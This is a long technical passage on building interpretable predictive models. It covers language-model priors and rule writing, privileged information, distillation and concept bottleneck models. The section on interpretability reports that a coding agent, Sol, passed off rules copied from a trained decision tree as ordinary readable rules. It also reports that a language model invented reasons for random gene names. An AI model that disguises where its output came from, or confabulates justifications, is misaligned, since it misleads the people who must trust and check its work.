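With the new prior, spike-and-slab regression also selected the amount of red blood cells transfused during surgery, which it had missed without that prior. This makes medical sense because transfusion is a known risk factor for kidney injury. But the selection is weak evidence of a new finding, since the scores draw on the same medical literature.

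### Testing how far to trust the scores

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, extend the idea to several kinds of model. Their system, Statsformer, trains versions of a lasso, boosted trees, a random forest and a support vector machine, each with a different degree of reliance on the scores. For the lasso, the penalty on feature j is

wⱼ = (vⱼ + ε)^(−α)

where vⱼ is higher for more important features and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With α = 0, the model ignores the scores. For trees, the scores change how often the algorithm considers each feature. Statsformer then combines all the versions in a weighted average, with weights chosen to predict held-out cases well.

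The researchers prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the average is almost as good as the best possible weighting of the same models. Apart from a correction for refitting the models on all the data, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(K log(LK/δ) / n)

where K is the number of folds in cross-validation, L the number of models and n the number of training cases. With 5 folds, 20 models, 189 cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.45. The guarantee is therefore weak for small datasets, where outside knowledge would be most useful.

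Statsformer did better in practice than this suggests. When the researchers inverted the scores to favour the wrong features, it performed about as well as it did without scores. With real scores, its error fell by 26% on a leukaemia dataset with 189 cases and 1,000 features, and by 0 to 5% on seven other datasets.

This is good evidence that feature names contain useful information, but the resulting model is usually a black box because it averages boosted trees and random forests with other models. An analyst who wanted an interpretable model could average only the lasso versions, since a weighted average of linear models is also linear.

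A language model can also help search for features, as in *An LLM-in-the-loop RL Framework for Bioinformatics Feature Selection* (2026), where it proposes and reviews choices during a trial-and-error search. On Messidor, an eye-disease dataset, accuracy was 76.72% with the language model and 71.55% without it. These percentages match 89 and 83 correct predictions out of 116, about a tenth of the dataset, so the gain may come from only six patients.

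### Writing new features

Scores can help a model choose between columns, but they cannot create the product term that solved the staircase light problem. A language model can write such a term if the column names or description make clear that a combination of columns matters.

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced a method called CAAFE that does this in a loop:

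1. The prompt gives the language model a description of the dataset, the column names and types, the share of missing values and ten random rows.
2. The language model writes code for one or more new columns, with a comment on why each should be useful.
3. CAAFE trains a model with and without the new columns on ten random splits of the training data. It keeps them if accuracy and AUC improve on average.
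4. The process repeats, for ten rounds in total.

One new column recorded whether a patient had both a temperature of at least 38°C and a runny nose. A doctor can understand this feature and judge whether it makes sense.

Hollmann and colleagues tested CAAFE with GPT-4 on 14 small datasets, where its features raised the average AUC of logistic regression from 0.749 to 0.769. TabPFN, a black-box foundation model for tables, reached 0.798 without new features, so CAAFE closed about two-fifths of the gap. But a method that adds and multiplies columns without using their names raised logistic regression's AUC to 0.764, so the language model's advantage was only 0.005. CAAFE tested its features with TabPFN, and might have done better if it had tested them with logistic regression.

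CAAFE also raised TabPFN's average AUC to 0.822, but about 77% of the total gain came from one dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games. It has one column for each of the nine squares, and the outcome is whether x has three in a row. CAAFE wrote features that count completed lines, each a combination of three columns, much like the product of the two switches. TabPFN's AUC on this dataset rose from 0.699 to 0.954. Without this dataset, the average gain was about 0.006. The dataset's description stated the rule for winning, and few medical datasets come with such a rule.

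*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes two other early methods that used the same idea in different settings. Aug-imodels (2023) used language models to improve interpretable models of text. FeatLLM (2024) was designed for tables with very few training examples. In most of its experiments, a language model wrote 200 rules for each class from at most 64 examples, and a simple learner then combined them. Each rule is readable, but with two classes there are 400 rules, and nobody could easily work through them all to check one prediction.

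*LATTEArena* (2026), a framework for evaluating features written by language models, cites a paper arguing that these models write too many simple features. FLAME, the method Li, Shi and Ward present in *Enhancing Predictive Model Learning via Domain-Knowledge Augmented Latent Feature Mining*, goes beyond combining columns by using a language model to infer unrecorded characteristics from recorded ones. Such a feature can have a clear name, but its value for a particular person is an estimate from a black-box model.

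### Writing the whole classifier

Kumar and colleagues had a language model write complete classifiers. Their system, CLIPPER, adapts SLIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm from 1999. SLIPPER builds each rule by searching through possible conditions, such as "age is at least 30". CLIPPER asks a language model for the rule instead. The rest of the training procedure is nearly the same:

1. Give every training case a weight, and set a default score that applies to everybody.
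2. Draw up to 100 cases, favouring those with high weights, and show them to the language model with the column names.
3. Ask for one rule that picks out a group of positive cases, made of conditions joined by "and".
4. Apply the rule to all the training cases. Let p be the total weight of the positive cases it covers and q the total weight of the negative ones.
5. Keep the rule if √p − √q is higher than for a rule that covers everybody. Otherwise, adjust the default score.
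6. Lower the weights of cases that the current rules classify well, raise those of cases they classify badly, and repeat.

An accepted rule has the weight

α = ½ log((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where ε is 1 divided by twice the number of training cases. To classify a new case, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the rules that cover it and the default score, and predicts "yes" if the total is positive. This step does not use a language model.

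In one run, CLIPPER had to predict from 250 training cases whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The language model proposed a rule for married people aged 30 or over with at least 13 years of education who worked at least 40 hours a week. The rule covered 0.141 of the weight in positive cases and 0.016 in negative ones, which gives α ≈ 1.04. Before rescaling, this multiplied the weights of the covered positive cases by about 0.35 and of the covered negative cases by about 2.8. The next rule therefore had to focus on people this one missed or misclassified.

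For a fair comparison of the two ways of writing rules, Kumar and colleagues also limited SLIPPER to 100 cases per rule. With 1,200 training cases, the average error over seven datasets was 22.5% for CLIPPER and 23.4% for SLIPPER. SLIPPER's error was 22.0% when it could search all the cases. A version of CLIPPER that showed the language model the best single condition for each feature, calculated from all the data, had an error of 21.7%.

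The rule sets were fairly short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version of CLIPPER and the amount of training data. Some runs produced far more, and one version's rule sets ranged from 1 to 74 rules with 2,000 training cases.

Other readable models did about as well without a language model. With 1,200 cases, a sum of 15 one-split trees also had an error of 21.7%. With 250 cases, its average error over eight datasets was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% for the best version of CLIPPER. RuleFit, which combines rules with a linear model, had an error of 22.2%. The study did not compare CLIPPER with a strong black-box model, so it does not show whether CLIPPER narrows the gap.

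Having the language model write one rule at a time reduced error. When it had to write a complete classifier in one step, its error with 1,200 cases was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% for a similar version of CLIPPER. Using a more capable model mattered less, as six models from different companies gave errors within 1.5 percentage points of one another when used in CLIPPER.

### What happens without meaningful names

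To find out how much CLIPPER relied on metadata, Kumar and colleagues removed the meaning from its data. They replaced the names of datasets, features, categories and outcomes with arbitrary codes such as "a01" and "v1", but left the numbers and missing values unchanged. They trained CLIPPER on ten samples of 250 cases from each of eight datasets, once with the real names and once with the codes. The table shows the average error in each dataset and the change in percentage points, with its standard error:

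| Dataset | Real names | Arbitrary codes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water safety | 38.8% | 42.1% | +3.3 ± 1.2 |
| Telecom customers leaving | 22.2% | 24.9% | +2.7 ± 0.4 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 33.5% | 36.0% | +2.5 ± 0.5 |
| Income (Adult) | 17.6% | 19.7% | +2.2 ± 0.3 |
| Bank marketing | 11.3% | 12.4% | +1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Loan repayment | 33.1% | 33.3% | +0.2 ± 0.6 |
| Stroke | 6.1% | 5.4% | −0.6 ± 0.3 |
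| Going to college | 19.0% | 16.8% | −2.2 ± 1.1 |
| Average | 22.7% | 23.8% | +1.1 ± 0.2 |

Removing the names raised CLIPPER's average error by 1.1 percentage points. SLIPPER, which does not use the names' meanings, had an error of 23.0% with 100 cases per rule and 23.1% with all cases. CLIPPER had a lower error than SLIPPER with the names but a higher error without them, so its advantage depended on the metadata.

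However, an analyst would gain less than 1.1 points from the names, because without meaningful names they would use SLIPPER or another conventional algorithm instead of CLIPPER. CLIPPER with the real names reduced the error by only 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with SLIPPER.

The average also includes some odd results. The largest change was in the water data, where predicting "unsafe" for every sample gives an error of about 39%. The names helped CLIPPER avoid rules that did worse than this baseline, but it did not clearly beat the baseline. In the stroke data, predicting "no stroke" for everybody gives an error of about 4.9%, lower than the error of either version of CLIPPER.

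In the college data, the column names seem to have made the predictions worse, perhaps because common assumptions about who goes to college did not fit these students. But the test may understate the value of metadata, because a language model can sometimes guess what a column means from its numbers alone. For example, a column of whole numbers from 18 to 90 is probably age.

### Could the language model have memorised the data?

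The Adult and COMPAS datasets have been public and widely analysed for years, so a language model's training text may include their rows, or articles about which features predict the outcome. Those articles may have used the same rows that researchers now hold out for testing, which would make the test unfair. Replacing the column names cannot show whether a model uses their meaning or recalls the dataset, because it removes both the meaning and the clues that would aid recall.

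Data that a language model cannot have seen provide a better test. Zhang and colleagues tested LLM-Lasso on unpublished lymphoma data, and Skinner and colleagues used unpublished kidney data. The scores improved predictions on both. LLM-Lasso also did well on a dataset about Spotify songs that appeared after the language models' training data ended. Memorisation of the datasets cannot explain these gains. The models could still draw on published research about the same diseases, but the methods are meant to use that kind of outside knowledge.

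Hollmann and colleagues included four datasets published after GPT-4's training data ended. CAAFE improved TabPFN's AUC on all four, by an average of 0.004. On the older datasets, the average gain was 0.003, excluding tic-tac-toe and another dataset whose description explained how it was constructed. The comparison shows no sign that memorisation inflated the results, but both gains are so small that any inflation could easily go undetected.

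CLIPPER's results on text are harder to interpret. On five well-known collections of messages and reviews, Kumar and colleagues gave CLIPPER and SLIPPER the same lists of words from each text. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. The researchers also tested both on identifying economics papers that used AI methods, using a newer dataset whose labels appeared after the language model's training data ended. With word lists and 100 examples, CLIPPER's error was 9.7% and SLIPPER's was 14.0%, but with 750 examples SLIPPER's error was slightly lower, at 8.4% compared with 9.0%.

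Memorisation may have contributed to CLIPPER's large advantage on the older collections. The newer task may also be easier to learn from the data, because a few technical terms could identify most of the AI papers. But CLIPPER had the lowest error on the new data, 6.9%, when it could read the full text, which SLIPPER cannot use.

A hospital with private records can avoid most of this uncertainty by comparing the methods on its own held-out patients, which is a more reliable guide to what it would gain than published results on well-known datasets.

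### Is the result fully interpretable?

A doctor could work through a short set of CLIPPER's rules by hand, so the finished model is simulatable. But it lacks algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because nobody can trace why the language model proposed one rule rather than another.

The explanations that come with the rules or scores do not solve this problem. Hollmann and colleagues warn that a language model can give a convincing but unfounded reason for a feature. In the LLM-Lasso experiment, for example, the model invented reasons for random gene names.

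One reply is that human experts also choose features and rules for reasons they cannot fully explain. Doctors can use a scoring card without knowing all of its designers' reasons for choosing each item. They can read the card and check its predictions on new patients, and they can do the same with rules from a language model.

This reply is convincing if the doctor only needs to know how the model makes a prediction. Readable code can also reveal a bias in the language model. Hollmann and colleagues made up a small dataset for predicting from a person's name whether they were a doctor or a nurse. GPT-4 proposed a feature for names ending in "a", with a comment that such names might be more common among women. Anyone who read the code could spot the problem and remove the feature.

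A bias in LLM-Lasso's scores would be harder to notice. If a language model gives a relevant feature a heavy penalty, the feature may be missing from the final formula. The analyst can look for such cases by refitting with η = 0 and comparing the selected features, but a doctor who sees only the final formula cannot.

Readable rules can also mislead people about where they came from. Kumar and colleagues asked several general-purpose coding agents to write classifiers by examining the data and proposing rules. In 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's Sol downloaded standard machine learning software. In one of these runs, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into ordinary if-then statements. When the researchers banned this approach, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules were as readable as rules based on outside knowledge, so a doctor could have followed every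 step of a prediction and still wrongly assumed that the rules reflected medical knowledge.

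## Can information used only in training improve a simple model?

A language model can help build a simple model and then take no part in its predictions. Analysts can use other information in the same way, including privileged information, which is available in training but missing for new patients. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a model that classifies biopsy images as cancerous or not. For past patients, the hospital also has a pathologist's written report on each image. But surgeons need an answer during the operation, before a pathologist could write a report, so the finished model must work from the image alone.

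Privileged information has helped in small and mostly artificial tests, but not in tests on large real datasets. A black-box model can also guide the training of a simple one, but the gains vary widely. In both cases the finished model stays readable, but it can't do better than the best model of its form.

### Learning from a pathologist's report

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Let yᵢ be +1 if image i shows cancer and −1 if it does not, and let xᵢ be the image's features. A linear SVM minimises

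½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ measures how far image i falls short of the margin. A cancer image with a score (w·xᵢ + b) of 1.4 has no slack. One with a score of 0.3 has a slack of 0.7, and one with a score of −0.5, which is on the wrong side of the boundary, has a slack of 1.5.

A large slack may mean that the boundary is in the wrong place, or just that the image is ambiguous. A report that mentions "abnormal cells of unclear origin" points to the second explanation. SVM+, which Vapnik introduced in 2006 and developed with Vashist in 2009, uses this clue by calculating each slack from the report's features, xᵢ*. It minimises

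½‖w‖² + (γ/2)‖w*‖² + C Σᵢ (w*·xᵢ* + b*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·xᵢ* + b*), where the calculated slack cannot be negative. Only w and b remain in the finished model, so a linear SVM+ is as readable as a linear SVM.

The report has to be numerical. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, describes how Vapnik and Vashist met this requirement for images of handwritten 5s and 8s. An expert wrote a poetic description of each digit, and they translated the descriptions into 21 features, such as "aggressiveness" on a scale from 0 to 2. Gavrilov also notes that SVM+ has four settings to tune instead of two, a drawback when data are scarce.

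### When the error bound improves

As an earlier section explained, estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n when some model in the set makes almost no errors. Vapnik and Izmailov calculate that about 320 training cases at the 1/n rate give an error bound of the same order as 100,000 at the 1/√n rate. They suspect that the slower rate comes from having more unknowns. For example, with 50 features and 200 images that no boundary separates perfectly, an SVM has to estimate 200 slacks, one for each image, as well as 50 coefficients.

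If pathologists could supply the slacks of the best possible rule, the bound would shrink at the fast rate of 1/n. They can't, so SVM+ has to learn a slack function from their reports. Let h be the VC dimension of the classifiers and h* that of the slack functions. The resulting bound has one part of order (h + h*)/n and another, from estimating the slack function, that is usually of order √(h*/n). The whole bound shrinks like 1/n only if the second part does, which requires an unusually informative report and a well-chosen set of slack functions.

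A simple slack function can still help at the usual rate. Suppose h is 50 and n is 200. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the ordinary bound is √(50/200) = 0.5. With h* = 2, the two parts of the SVM+ bound are 0.26 and 0.10, and their total of 0.36 is an improvement. With h* = 50, each part is 0.5, so the total is 1 and the guarantee is worse than without the report.

Sharoni and Sabato (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* for a related method, which uses a function of the privileged information to mark training cases to ignore. They found an error in a formula from Pechyony and Vapnik's *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* and proved that the method's worst-case guarantees cannot improve on those of ordinary training unless the capacity of the privileged functions is similar to or lower than that of the classifiers. Functions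 of a few ratings by a pathologist could meet this condition more easily than functions of a high-resolution scan.

Early experiments were encouraging. In *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) improved image classification with privileged tags, attributes and boxes drawn around objects. They think the extra information indicated which images were easy or hard. Vapnik and Izmailov tried to detect targets in aerial video using 15 features from a low-resolution camera, with 116 from a high-resolution camera as privileged information. They trained a regression to predict each privileged feature from the 15 ordinary ones, then added the predictions to the classifier's inputs. With 192 training cases, this closed almost 70% of the gap in error rate between classifiers trained on each camera's features. But the classifier was an SVM with a curved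 boundary and 131 inputs, so it was hardly interpretable.

### Distilling a better model's predictions

Distillation trains a simple model, called the student, to imitate the predictions of a better one, called the teacher. The student minimises the average over training cases of

(1 − λ) · loss(yᵢ, student's prediction) + λ · loss(sᵢ, student's prediction)

where sᵢ is the teacher's probability for case i, or "soft label", and λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher. Before converting the teacher's scores into probabilities, the analyst divides them by a temperature T. If the teacher scores cancer at 4 and no cancer at 0, the soft label is 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2. A soft label of 55% marks a case as borderline, which a plain "yes" cannot do.

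Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined the two ideas. Their method trains the teacher on the privileged information alone, calculates its soft labels, and then trains the student on the ordinary features with both kinds of label. They tested it with logistic regression in four simulations, each with 50 features and 200 training cases:

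| Privileged information | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the true boundary (labels are noisy) | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Noise-free versions of the features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| Three features that matter, different in each case | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The first and third teachers helped because their information clarified how the ordinary features relate to the outcome. In the second simulation, knowing the clean features of past cases did not help remove the noise from new ones, and the small gain was not statistically significant. In the fourth simulation, the correct rule was not linear in the ordinary features, so a linear student could not represent it, however good its teacher.

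### Do the gains come from the extra information?

*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of these experiments and found no solid evidence that privileged information helps in realistic settings. In the first simulation, the accuracy of the student without a teacher rose from 87% with 200 cases to 92% with 500 and 95% with 2,000. The student with a teacher stayed at 95% throughout, so its advantage at 200 cases had disappeared by 2,000.

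In another of the original experiments, the teacher saw sharp images of handwritten digits and the student saw blurry ones. Lopez-Paz and colleagues reported a clear gain with 300 or 500 images. Provodin and colleagues found that the original models had trained for only 50 passes through the data, and that the gain disappeared when all the models trained for longer.

They also examined TRAM, a neural network with two output branches, only one of which receives the privileged information. The branches share their early layers, which TRAM trains through the privileged branch. In a simulation with unreliable labels, replacing the privileged information with zeros gave the same results, so TRAM's faster training must have come from its design.

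Finally, they tested both methods on four real datasets. The teacher in this table uses the privileged information for new cases too:

| Dataset | No privileged information | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers (AUC) | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| Heart disease (AUC) | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.837 |
| Hazardous asteroids (accuracy) | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
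| Smoking or drinking (accuracy) | 69.1% | 69.1% | 66.5% | 73.1% |

The privileged information was useful in every dataset, as the teacher's results show, but neither method passed the benefit on to the student.

These results are strong evidence against using the methods on large datasets. They are weaker evidence about a hospital with 200 biopsies, because the three datasets whose sizes the paper gives have between about 90,000 and 900,000 cases, which leaves little estimation error to remove. The students were also neural networks rather than interpretable models. Some of the privileged information was ordinary columns, such as age and income in the heart data, which are unlike an expert's explanation of each case.

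Distillation may be more useful when many cases have no label. Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained a teacher on 300 labelled photographs, then used it to produce soft labels for a full set of 50,000. The student received only noisy versions of the photographs. Its performance improved significantly when it was trained with all the soft labels, but not when it was trained with only those for the 300 labelled photographs. A hospital with thousands of biopsy images and reports but few confirmed diagnoses could try the same approach.

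### Reweighting the training cases

A teacher can also guide a simple model by changing how much each training case counts. Sharoni and Sabato cite a proof that an SVM with suitable case weights can reproduce any SVM+ solution, so this approach is closely related to SVM+.

Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss (2020), in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know*, take the weights from a black box trained on the same table. Their method, SRatio, first trains the simple model normally. It then gives each case the weight

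w = (black box's probability for the true class) / (simple model's probability for the true class)

and retrains the simple model. If the black box gives the true class 90% and the simple model gives it 45%, the case gets a weight of 2. If both give it 90%, the weight is 1. The retrained model therefore concentrates on cases that it found hard but the black box found easy. Weights above a chosen limit become zero, because such cases are probably too hard for the simple model.

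In practice, the numerator is an average over several versions of the black box. For 100 boosted trees, the versions are the first 10 trees, the first 20 and so on. The average includes only versions that are clearly more accurate than the simple model.

The table shows the average error over ten random splits when boosted trees guided a single decision tree:

| Dataset | Tree | Reweighted tree | Boosted trees |
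|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 4.49% | 4.06% | 4.06% |
| Human activity | 7.93% | 7.15% | 6.32% |
| Ionosphere | 10.95% | 8.57% | 8.10% |
| Heart disease | 23.88% | 22.77% | 15.55% |
| Ovarian cancer | 15.62% | 15.62% | 4.68% |
| Waveform | 25.43% | 25.06% | 12.96% |

On the first three datasets, the gap was under three percentage points, and reweighting closed about half of it or more. On the other three, the gap was over eight points, and reweighting closed at most 13% of it. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that the weights help because standard tree algorithms can miss a better tree. That would explain this pattern, since weights can help an algorithm find a better tree only if one exists. In the staircase light example, reweighting could only change which of the four rows a linear rule gets wrong.

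Switching to a different readable model sometimes reduced error much more than reweighting did. Without reweighting, a linear SVM had an error of 14.70% on the waveform data and 1.56% on the ovarian cancer data, where its error was lower than that of the boosted trees. Dhurandhar and colleagues also trained the simple trees on the boosted model's yes/no predictions instead of the true labels, but this left the simple trees' average error over the six datasets almost unchanged.

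### Turning a black box's curves into features

An analyst can raise the limit on a simple model by giving it better features. SAFE, a method that Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, introduced, extracts them from a black box in four steps:

1. Train a black box on the table.
2. Draw its partial dependence curve for each numerical feature.
3. Cut the feature into ranges where the curve changes level, and merge categories that the black box treats alike.
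4. Train a simple model, such as logistic regression, on the resulting yes/no features.

In one artificial dataset, the outcome depended on two features. The first ran from −5 to 5, and its effect jumped at −3 and 2.5. The second had 40 categories that formed three groups. SAFE recovered the three ranges of the first feature and came close to the true groups of the second. The accuracy of logistic regression rose from 73.6% to 97.6%, compared with 96.0% for the black box. But the researchers used the test data to choose how finely to divide the features, which makes SAFE look better than it would on new data.

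In *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) tested SAFE on 30 datasets without tuning this setting on test data. With tuned boosted trees as the black box, SAFE raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.75 to 0.86 on the electricity dataset, where the black box reached 0.92. But it lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.77 on the scene dataset, and from 1.00 to 0.74 on the tic-tac-toe games from the previous section. SAFE probably merged categories there that logistic regression needed to keep separate.

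The paper reports no significant overall loss of AUC compared with the black boxes, and *Simpler is better* (2021), the journal version, calls the superiority of complex models a "common myth". The evidence for this is weak. The significance test did not pair results by dataset, so differences between datasets could hide a consistent loss. The boosted models used only one-split trees, and a sum of such trees is already a GAM, so comparing against them could not show how much accuracy a model gains from interactions.

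SAFE examines one feature at a time, so it cannot transfer interactions between features. In monks-problems-1, an artificial dataset, the label depends partly on whether two features match. An SVM with a curved boundary had an AUC of 1.00 on this dataset. Logistic regression had 0.70 with the original features and 0.71 with the features SAFE extracted from the SVM.

### Finding interactions with a foundation model

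*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with TabDistill. This method uses TabPFN, the tabular foundation model, to choose interaction terms for an explainable boosting machine (EBM). TabPFN was trained on artificial tables, so it has learned general ways that columns can relate to outcomes but has no medical knowledge. This general training can be valuable. *TabPFN* (2025), an explanation of the model for statisticians, found that it sometimes predicts better than the lasso even when the lasso's assumptions are correct.

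TabDistill gives TabPFN the training data, then masks different combinations of features in each case and records how the prediction changes. This shows which features have a joint effect beyond their separate effects. The combinations that appear in the most cases become terms in the EBM, which then makes predictions without TabPFN.

Jia and colleagues tested nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 small datasets, allowing the EBM between one and eight interaction terms. On numerical outcomes, TabDistill's average rank was 3.5, compared with 4.6 for the EBM's usual method. On classification, the ranks were 3.1 and 3.8. These ranks do not measure how much the predictions improved.

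The researchers also compared the resulting EBM with black boxes on one collection of datasets with numerical outcomes. Among six models, the EBM had an average rank of 2.3, behind TabPFN at 1.6 but ahead of XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, at 3.3. They did not include an EBM with its usual interactions, so the comparison cannot show how much of this result is due to TabDistill.

All the datasets had fewer than 10 features, so there were at most 36 possible pairs. Choosing the right interactions should matter more in datasets with more features. TabDistill can also choose combinations of three features, which the EBM's usual method cannot find. But these are harder for a doctor to read than pairs, because a pair fits on a single heat map and a three-feature term needs a separate map for each value of the third feature.

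## Can human-named concepts make a neural network both readable and accurate?

Most of the methods so far start from columns that people can already understand, which photographs and pages of text don't have. For these, a network can first predict human-named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predict the outcome from those concepts alone. In several tests, networks of this kind came within a few percentage points of a black box, and on one medical task they did slightly better. However, their training examples need concept labels, and the part of the network that recognises the concepts is still opaque.

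### Why pixels need a different kind of metadata

Co-data and column names describe features, so they are of little use for photographs, where no pixel has a fixed meaning. Raw text has a similar problem, since "sharp" can describe a knife or a pain. Concept labels instead describe whole examples. For instance, a label can indicate whether the bird in a photograph has a curved beak.

### Predicting concepts first

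Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an idea that researchers had applied to faces and animals in 2009. Ordinary neural networks soon overtook those early systems, which helped create the impression that using concepts costs accuracy. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g, usually a deep network, turns an image x into k concept scores. The function f computes a prediction ŷ from these scores alone. To convert an ordinary network to this design, a developer resizes one of its layers to k units and trains each unit to match one concept. Training requires both concept labels c and outcomes y, but predicting the outcome for a new image requires neither.

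There are three ways to train the two functions:

- Independent training fits g to predict the concept labels from the images, and separately fits f to predict the outcome from the true labels.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once.

Joint training minimises

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where L_Y is the loss on the outcome, L_C is the loss on each concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary black box. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

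With independent training, f learns from labels that are exactly 0 or 1 but later receives uncertain scores such as 0.2. Sequential training avoids this mismatch. Joint training can also adjust the concept scores to help predict the outcome, which tends to improve accuracy but can make the scores a worse measure of the concepts they are named after.

### Correcting a wrong concept

The yellow-billed cuckoo and the black-billed cuckoo look much alike. Suppose an independently trained model separates them with this invented formula, where a positive total means yellow-billed:

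4 × (yellow bill) + 2 × (reddish wings) − 3

In one photograph, the bill is in shadow. The network gives "yellow bill" a score of 0.2 and "reddish wings" a score of 0.6, so the total is −1. Logistic regression converts this into a 27% probability that the bird is a yellow-billed cuckoo, and the model predicts the wrong species.

A birdwatcher who checks the scores and sees some yellow on the bill can change that score from 0.2 to 1. The total then rises to 2.2 and the probability to 90%. This correction is called an intervention, and it requires the person to recognise a yellow bill but not to know the species.

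Interventions are more complicated in sequential and joint classifiers, where f receives raw scores, which have no fixed range, instead of probabilities. Koh and colleagues replaced a wrong score with the 95th or 5th percentile of the training scores.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, so the concept need not cause the outcome for the intervention to help. For example, correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction even if swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it.

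### The original tests on birds and knees

Most research on concept bottlenecks uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. One crowd worker per photograph judged 312 visual attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, for a total of about 3.7 million judgements.

Because these labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. All photographs of a species therefore have the same labels, even if a branch hides the wings or the female is a different colour. Koh and colleagues also dropped attributes that were present in too few species, which left 112 concepts.

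Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels agree with the crowd workers' judgements on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model can therefore score well on the concepts by recognising the species, without using the part of the bird that the concept describes.

The second dataset contains 36,369 knee X-rays. The task is to predict a radiologist's grade for arthritis, from 0 to 3. Radiologists also rated ten concepts for each X-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

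The table compares the bottleneck models with two black boxes. One of the black boxes also learned to predict the concepts, but it did not have to use them to make its final prediction.

| Model | Bird species error | Knee grade error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Black box | 17.5% | 0.441 |
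| Black box that also learns concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from much older image networks. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the plain black box's. It was 3.7 points higher than that of the black box that used the same concept labels, which is the fairer comparison.

On the knee task, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the plain black box. Some of that advantage came from the extra labels, since learning the concepts also helped the black box. The sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the plain black box trained on all of it. The knee task suits this method unusually well because radiologists use the same ten findings to decide the grade.

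Koh and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a bottleneck can help. They consider linear models in which the outcome depends on the d inputs only through k concepts. With enough training data, the estimation error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an ordinary linear model, is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the outcome and in the concepts. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10 concepts, and σ_Y² is 1. If σ_C² is 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.10. If the concepts are as noisy as the outcome, it is at most about 0.5. The bottleneck is most useful when the concepts are few and easier to label reliably than the outcome, but the result assumes that the list of concepts is complete.

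Concepts also reduced errors when image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The black box misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, which made the network less likely to associate it with any one of them.

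The researchers simulated interventions by replacing predicted scores with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. These results assume that people never make mistakes about concepts. The bird results also assume that all members of a species look the same.

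High accuracy did not guarantee that interventions would work. When a joint knee model was trained with too little weight on the concepts, replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Interventions also helped less when f was a linear model than when it was a small neural network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. This result is awkward because the linear model is easier to read, and Koh and colleagues could not explain it.

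The bird models did use a linear f, but it has 22,400 coefficients, one for each pair of concept and species. A birdwatcher can check the few concepts that contributed most to one prediction, but could hardly work through the whole model.

### Why an incomplete list caps accuracy

If two equally common species have the same label for every concept, a model that sees only the true concept labels can do no better than guess between them. More photographs would not reduce this error, because it is approximation error. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a concept list that omits "scales", which makes reptiles hard to recognise.

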